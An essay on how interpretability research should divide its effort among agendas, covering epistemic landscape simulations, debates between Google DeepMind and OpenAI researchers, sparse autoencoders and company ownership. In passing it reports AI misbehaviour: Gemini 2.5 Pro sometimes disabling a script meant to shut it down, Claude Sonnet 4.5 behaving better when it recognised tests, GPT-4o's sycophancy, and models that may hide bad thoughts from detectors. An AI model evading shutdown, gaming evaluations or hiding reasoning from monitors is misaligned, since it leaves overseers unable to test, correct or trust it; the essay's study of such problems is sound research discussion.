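Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, think that in most research one group's discovery opens up further questions for others, unlike the race to find a molecule's structure, which has a clear end. They represent a research topic as a landscape. Each point is an approach (a combination of question, instruments, analysis and background theory), and its height is the importance of what scientists would find by using it. Scientists can't see the landscape in advance, so they have to explore it.

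Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of scientist. "Controls" look for better approaches without considering what others do, "followers" prefer approaches that others have tried, and "mavericks" avoid them. Followers did worse than controls, while mavericks did far better than either. In mixed groups, mavericks also made followers more productive. This seems to support funding some people mainly because they are trying something different.

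The evidence for it is weak, however. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found errors in the code for two of the three strategies. The article's description implied that controls in a flat part of the landscape would mostly walk in a straight line, but in the program they stood still 98% of the time. Groups of ten controls took an average of 6,075 steps to find both of the landscape's peaks. Ten scientists who wandered at random until they reached a slope took 249. (The comparison somewhat favours the wanderers, because they could tell which way was uphill and the controls had to find out by trial.)

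Alexander and colleagues then tried more rugged landscapes and found that learning from others helped only in particular circumstances. Whether dividing labour helps depends on the landscape's shape, which scientists may have no way to know. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduced the original results in another programming language but found that small changes to the scientists' rules could matter.

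Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, points out that the original model seems to imply that everyone should be a maverick, and attributes this to implausible modelling choices. Her own landscape model shows a benefit from combining scientists who explore with scientists who follow, subject to one restriction. The general idea of dividing labor this way may be right, but a funder can't use any of these simulations to decide how many mavericks to support.

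### Keeping several systems alive

Kitcher thought it was good for chemistry that Joseph Priestley and a few others gave every chance to the theory of phlogiston, a substance supposedly released in burning. But he did not want many chemists to join them, or the effort to continue for ever. He and Zollman both value diversity as a step towards agreement. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, does not limit its value to that. In *Is Water H₂O?* (2012), he argues that a science should actively maintain several "systems of practice", coherent sets of activities with their own aims, concepts and methods.

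Chang gives two kinds of reason for pursuing several systems at once. First, each system is insurance in case the others fail, and may also achieve something they can't. Phlogiston theory, for instance, had an explanation of why metals resemble one another, which Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry lacked. Second, systems can benefit from competing, borrowing from each other or combining their results. Satellite navigation, for example, combines Newtonian mechanics with corrections from relativity.

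Chang's first reason changes the arithmetic. The invented example counted success on both agendas as no better than success on one. Suppose instead that A and B would give people different things of equal value, such as a way to detect dangerous behaviour and a way to remove it. The expected number of successes is then 0.39 with everyone on A and 0.35 + 0.15 ≈ 0.49 with the 60/40 split. The split has the higher expected number even if B can succeed only where A does, because the two probabilities are added however they are related. Agendas with different purposes can therefore be worth pursuing together even if they share assumptions. When two agendas would provide the same thing, Chang's case is weaker and depends more on insurance and on what researchers on each agenda can learn from the other.

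A field also has reason to keep several approaches going if the problem may change. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil show in *Learning Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* that a community in which everyone takes the currently best action is slower to notice that conditions have changed. Fast communication makes this worse, because people quickly find the best action and copy it. Interpretability may face such changes whenever developers adopt a new architecture. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 is a possible example, because architectural changes reportedly made its last layer easy to interpret.

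## The dispute over concentrating or spreading interpretability research

Interpretability researchers have argued over how to divide their effort since at least 2023, mostly in essays and the comments on them. In the first week of December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI published opposing views of what the field should do. Participants argue from what particular methods have achieved and from how long they think the field has before dangerous systems arrive, and few use formal models.

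### Two meanings of "portfolio"

People in this debate use "portfolio" for two decisions. One is how to divide interpretability research among agendas, such as those built on neurons, latents or parameter components. The other is how much of AI safety work should go to interpretability. A funder could give interpretability a tenth of its safety budget and spread the money over five agendas, or give it half and fund only one.

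Neel Nanda's 2025 argument for "defence in depth" is about how large a part interpretability should play in AI safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that he hoped for something like an MRI scan of a model. Some people in AI safety go further and consider interpretability the only reliable way to detect deception, since a model can presumably fake its answers more easily than its internal computation. Nanda used to agree. He now thinks people who argue this hold tests of a model's outputs to a standard that interpretability can't meet either, because researchers miss things and have no record of the right answer to check their explanations against. To show that a model has no mechanism for deception, they would also have to know how much of the model they need to understand, and nobody can say whether 90% or 99.99% would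 be enough.

Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer of protection among several, because even an inaccurate method is useful if its mistakes differ from those of the other layers. In a hypothetical example, a test of outputs misses 10% of dangerous actions and a probe misses 40%. If the misses are independent and the developer responds to either alarm, only 4% escape. If the probe misses everything the output test misses, it adds nothing and 10% still escape. Because probes are cheap, Nanda suggests using them to decide when to run a more expensive check. If the output test were that check and the misses were independent, this would save money but let 46% of dangerous actions through, because an action would be caught only if both methods flagged it.

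For this purpose, the best interpretability agenda may be the one whose errors overlap least with those of the other safeguards, even if another agenda explains more.

### Choosing methods by measurable tasks

In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team announced that it had stopped aiming to reverse engineer networks completely. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, such as models behaving differently when they are being tested, and then looks for a proxy task, a measurable version of the problem in a current model. It tries the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develops a new method only if those fail.

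Their main example is work by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. A single pair of contrasting prompts was enough to find the direction, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that, in experiments like this, it is hard to show that the intervention removed the awareness and did not cause the bad behaviour as a side effect.

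In another investigation, the team asked why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. This result supports trying simple methods first, but it is weaker support for interpretability, because the researchers never had to look at the model's activations.

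In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), Yogesh objects that this approach judges methods by whether they improve a metric, such as the rate of deception, rather than by whether they teach researchers how a model computes. Methods that use a model's internals are resource-intensive, and under the pragmatic approach they have to compete on these metrics with methods that ignore the internals. Yogesh expects the metrics to displace understanding as the standard, so that researchers continue work that beats the baselines, even if it explains little, and stop work that reveals real structure but improves no metric.

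Yogesh thinks natural language autoencoders fail on both counts, because nobody can trace a statement in a description to a part of the activation, and the description may be false. That seems too harsh, since the descriptions helped auditors find a model's hidden motivation. But those auditors outperformed only other auditors with interpretability tools, which doesn't address the complaint that interpretability methods perform worse than methods that need fewer resources.

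Google DeepMind's researchers partly answer this by arguing that a proxy task can itself test understanding. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged other researchers, who weren't told the goal, to find it. A team can also predict what an intervention will do and check the result. Tasks like these bring the two scores closer together, but they don't remove the pressure Yogesh describes, because a laboratory under a deadline will usually find it easier to justify work that lowers the rate of deception than work that yields a correct prediction about a circuit.

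A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also objected that important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years. The team's members disagree about the value of basic science, but they think some fraction of the field should pursue it. They add that researchers enjoy this kind of work and so probably do too much of it already, so the next person to join the field should be a pragmatist. This advice depends on the current balance of the field rather than on which method is best, and it could become wrong if enough people followed it.

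### Full understanding as the goal

Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should keep aiming for a full understanding of networks. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by having it print occasional messages. Each message gives a little information, and a wrong assumption can survive many of them. A debugger, which displays the program's state directly, exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects a mechanistic account of a network to expose wrong assumptions in the same way when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is honest or that it is scheming.

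His other reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. Researchers who understand why a safety technique works can better predict which changes will break it. Without that understanding, they may get no warning before it fails.

Gao argues that ambitious research does get feedback. Researchers can replace a network's activations with ones simulated from written explanations, or switch off everything outside a proposed circuit, and measure how much worse the network performs. He says every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far. This doesn't discourage him, since it leaves plenty of progress to measure, but he thinks it gives researchers little incentive to adopt stricter tests, because they may work harder for a result that looks no more impressive than the last one.

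As evidence of progress, Gao compares two sets of circuits. In 2022 researchers explained how GPT-2 Small chooses between two names, such as "Mary" and "John", to complete a sentence. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not cover the MLPs. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because his team trained new networks that were meant to be easy to interpret. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the project "a very ambitious bet" and a complement to the analysis of ordinary networks.

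That difference makes the project more valuable to a field that wants to spread its risks. Gao's sparse networks could be understandable even if ordinary networks are not. In that case, the results would be useful only if developers could afford to build models this way or could transfer the explanations to existing models.

One reply to Gao questions the goal but supports the research. The commenter considers "full understanding" impossible if it means that a person can answer any question about a model, because models contain more detail than a person can hold. Unlimited time for one question wouldn't help much, since the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. If the aim is only to get more reliable answers than other methods give, it is unclear why that aim should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter still wants most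 of these agendas in "the overall portfolio", because they may provide new abilities and are more likely to apply to very different systems.

Another commenter defends ambitious research because the alternatives are limited. If developers train a model until a detector stops detecting bad thoughts, the model may learn to hide them. Researchers who understood what caused the thoughts could correct the cause directly. The commenter would call an agenda promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

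Gao and the Google DeepMind team disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. The team describes ambitious reverse engineering as "one bet among several" and does not want it to stop. Gao and the team disagree mainly about how soon results are needed and what counts as evidence of progress. The team gives extra weight to work that would be useful if AGI arrived in two to five years, and nobody can settle the question of deadlines by studying networks. The team also wants to judge ambitious research by its results on practical tasks, whereas Gao considers a more rigorous explanation of a small model to be progress even if it doesn't yet help with any task.

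### How large interpretability's share should be

Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, is sceptical of the whole field. He reviews 20 reasons Nanda gave for doing interpretability research and rejects most of them, usually because another method seems likely to do the job better. For example, one plan is to list all of a model's features and look for dangerous ones. Segerie replies that a feature for guns may only show that the model can recognise a gun. He argues that danger comes from how features combine, and from abilities such as hacking that people can test without looking inside the model. An auditor might also find no plan to deceive because the model has not made one yet, even though it would deceive people given the opportunity.

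A critic in the comments on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* called this the wrong way to think about new science, because nobody could have described the useful applications of electricity before anyone understood it. The same critic conceded that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight, judging by Segerie's figures for junior researchers' projects. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* objects that Segerie moves too quickly from pessimism about reverse engineering to pessimism about more modest aims.

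The evidence since 2023 is mixed. Segerie predicted that if Google DeepMind ever found deception in a model, it would probably do so through ordinary prompting. The Gemini investigation fits his view of how such discoveries happen, although it found confusion rather than deception. The Sonnet 4.5 audit counts against his view, because behavioural tests had stopped working and changing the model's activations partly restored them.

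Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers the sceptics one claim at a time. In response to the claim that interpretability has not improved AI, he points out that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. He also counts as interpretability the informal analysis behind better ways of representing word positions in transformers. Such a broad definition makes it easy to argue that interpretability has improved AI, but the argument then does little to show the value of research on neurons or latents in particular.

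Potts finds the criticism about safety the hardest to answer. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and its system prompt. As far as the public knows, no analysis of its internals helped them foresee the problem or fix it. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would put massive effort into adversarial testing. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail eventually.

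This is a sensible way to combine the two sides, since a method can be worth investing in years before it should be trusted. Potts also recommends deeper theory and more work on topics outside AI safety, almost the opposite of what the pragmatists advise. Following both recommendations would at least give the field a variety of aims.

### One tool or several

Dan Balsam of Goodfire doubts that researchers will settle on a single tool. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said he expected them to use something like block-sparse featurizers for the residual stream and parameter decomposition for attention. He considers MLPs fairly sparse and tractable already. He sees interpretability methods as competing proposals for how to divide a network into small subnetworks, only a few of which matter at a time.

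If Balsam is right, the agendas usually seen as rivals for the same goal are developing tools for different parts of the network, and someone who wants to explain a whole behaviour may need all three. If each tool has an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that all three work is only 12.5%, but a field that put everyone on the residual stream would have no chance of explaining the rest of the network. Success is also harder to judge, because a good tool for one part may look useless until the other tools are ready.

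His colleague Cammarata speculates that studying the network's own mechanisms may be most of what researchers need. They would look directly at neurons and circuits and test explanations with large numbers of AI agents. He contrasts this with starting from hypothetical features and training ever more sophisticated second models to extract them. He thinks the field started with the first approach and fell back on the second because networks looked tangled. If they aren't, much of the work on the second approach is unnecessary.

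Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. It supports a smaller shift than it may seem to, because his evidence is strongest for MLP neurons and weaker for the residual stream and attention. He and Balsam could therefore agree about neurons and still disagree about how much of the network needs another tool.

### Sparse autoencoders as a case of concentration

The rush into sparse autoencoders after *Towards Monosemanticity* is the closest the field has come to testing what happens when research concentrates on one approach. The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 working on them. János Kramár, a member of the team, lists two posts on improved autoencoder designs before the one announcing that the team was pulling back from them.

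Google DeepMind's researchers now think they made serious tactical errors. They had hoped that autoencoders would provide an interpretable version of any activation. They feel that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* they learned little about whether this was possible. Instead they measured and improved how accurately autoencoders reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, but they had no way to tell how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would let anyone do. They learned more by testing predictions about use, such as the prediction that classifiers built on a few latents would work better on unfamiliar data, which proved mostly false. They still value autoencoders for exploration, but they did not think the benefits justified the field's level of investment.

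Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. According to an encyclopedia article that PrivacyTools hosts, 20% of projects in the summer 2023 cohort of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, were on mechanistic interpretability. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports that Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026, less than a year after its previous round. These figures cover interpretability as a whole and don't show how many people worked on autoencoders rather than neurons, so the evidence for the concentration comes mainly from people who took part in it.

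The clearest drawback of concentrating research was delay. Comparisons with simple classifiers and prompting required few resources, but researchers published the decisive ones only in 2025. Neurons may also have received too little attention. Researchers could have switched to the activations inside the MLP in 2023, as Arora and colleagues later did, and probably would have done so sooner if more people had been working on neurons.

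A defender of concentration has good replies. Neurons had scored very badly on the 2023 tests, so moving away from them was reasonable on the evidence at the time. Because many people used the same tool, they could share code and trained dictionaries, and they found its faults within about two years. Other agendas also use what this work produced. Transcoders and attribution graphs developed from it, and researchers have used latents to find a hidden goal and to check the J-space. Some tools that later made neurons look better, such as automated descriptions, improved during the same period.

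AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* criticizes the field as a whole. It argues that companies and institutes have put talent and millions of dollars into many interpretability projects over a decade and a half, and that no result has lasted. If so, dividing the effort more evenly among approaches would also have failed.

One episode isn't enough to choose among these readings. There is no second field that kept half its people on neurons to compare with, and people chose this example after they knew how it had turned out. Suppose one person believes that a concentrated field fails to reach its goal 61% of the time, and another believes it fails 70% of the time. An observer who thought both views equally likely and then saw one failure should raise the second view only from 50% to 53%. Even calling the episode a failure is premature, because the goal was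 never precise and the return to neurons rests heavily on Goodfire's own measurements.

The episode is better evidence about when to compare autoencoders with simpler methods than about whether to invest in them. Waiting two years to make that comparison had little benefit.

### Proposals for dividing the work

Reserving a share of the field for minority agendas is the most direct safeguard, and the possible loss can be small. In the invented field of 100 researchers all working on agenda A, moving ten to B raises the chance of success from 0.39 to 0.42 if the agendas succeed independently. That is about half the gain from the 60/40 split. If B can succeed only where A does, the reserve lowers the field's chances by less than 0.01. With hundreds of researchers, a tenth of the field could form several teams, but not enough to pursue every idea.

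It is hard to decide who qualifies. In 2023 a committee might have rejected work on neurons as an approach that had already failed, and counted another autoencoder design as a new agenda. A better rule would favour work that doesn't depend on the main agenda's assumptions, but the committee would also need some independence. According to the encyclopedia article, Chris Olah wrote the interpretability prompt for the funder Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for research on AI risks, which included work on understanding networks mechanistically. He was well qualified, but a prompt like this can let one person's view of the field influence many projects.

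Common benchmarks would let funders compare agendas, provided that the benchmarks don't depend on a particular unit of analysis. A test of reconstruction error makes little sense for a method that uses the network's own neurons. The hunt for a hidden goal is fairer because it is scored only on whether researchers find the goal, but success on models with artificial secrets may not carry over to real ones. A benchmark can also measure the wrong skill. Google DeepMind's researchers describe a lie detector that catches models only when they explicitly decide to lie, so it does perfectly on a test but fails against strategic deception. Chanin's audit of autoencoder tests also shows that a popular benchmark can be too noisy to rank similar methods.

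The best argument for simple baselines is the history of autoencoders. A researcher who claims that a method detects or changes a behaviour should compare it with prompting, a linear classifier and other simple alternatives from the start. Yogesh's objection applies only if every project has to make this comparison. A researcher who claims to have explained a mechanism should predict the result of an intervention that nobody has tried. Google DeepMind's researchers similarly consider baselines crucial for a new method and predictions more important for a new explanation. Researchers would have to state which kind of claim they are making, and that would also meet Yogesh's demand for honesty about the score.

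Publishing negative results saves others from repeating the work. When Nanda's team announced its change of direction, one commenter thanked him because "Most people pivot quietly." But a negative result can do harm if people read too much into it. The low scores for neurons in 2023 and the 1954 study that found no bacteria in the stomach were both negative results, and both were true of the methods used. A useful report would therefore say what the researchers tried, on which models, and what change in the tools would make the question worth reopening.

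Google DeepMind's researchers also propose criteria for stopping. They give an exploratory project about two weeks to show early evidence of promise. If the team has not found a task to validate the work by then, they recommend extending the deadline at most once. They allow longer for work that produces results more slowly, such as designing new architectures. These limits suit a single experiment much better than a research agenda. Two weeks would not have been enough to develop parameter decomposition, let alone apply it to a language model.

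*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* suggests a more lenient standard for research agendas. Each should either show rising performance on some task or have a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful. A good story can easily satisfy the second condition, so it would help if supporters named in advance a result that would count against their argument. For sparse autoencoders, the prediction about classifiers on unfamiliar data could have been such a test. An agenda can continue after one failed prediction, but its supporters should have to justify again why it needs the same number of staff.

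Researchers can also check a finding made with one unit of analysis by using another. In an example Balsam describes, language models consistently say yes when someone who has had four drinks asks whether to drive home because everyone else has had eight. A researcher at Goodfire traced the mistake to one neuron whose activity increased with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough. Strengthening the neuron corrected the answer, reportedly without side effects. A second team could look for the same mechanism with parameter decomposition, and both teams could predict what would happen if the drinks were changed to medicines. If their predictions differed, at least one account would be wrong. Agreement would be more convincing if the two methods had different weaknesses, so checking latents with transcoders would add less than checking them with neurons. Cross-checks take more work than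 a single analysis, so it makes sense to save them for findings that people will rely on.

### Company ownership

Companies already decide much of how effort is divided among approaches, because they employ many of the researchers and control access to the largest models. Goodfire alone hosts Cammarata's work on neurons, the work on block-sparse featurizers, and much of the research on parameter decomposition. This diversity is useful, but the agendas all belong to one company and depend on the same revenue. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* sets out the company's aim of using interpretability to steer how models train. A theory that explained small networks very well but could never guide training would suit that aim less.

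The arrangement could have become narrower if OpenAI had bought Goodfire. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on The Information, describes talks in which a senior OpenAI manager proposed buying the company for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation. Goodfire's managers thought it could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. Anthropic had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks.

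A takeover might not have ended any of these agendas, and OpenAI could have given them more computing power. But it would have put several approaches under one management, which could then have stopped them all at once or kept their results private. One commenter on Gao's essay welcomed the different strategies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as long as both teams continued to publish.

Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI shows how access and openness can conflict. Goodfire will send researchers to work inside OpenAI, where they can examine models during training, which outsiders normally can't. IT之家 reports that the results will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and that Goodfire plans to publish some of them over time. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's promise to give outside evaluators the same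 access as employees.

Apollo Research, another participant, has more explicit terms. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not to remove findings just because they are unfavourable. Similar terms for Goodfire would let researchers elsewhere learn which of its methods worked on OpenAI's models and which failed.
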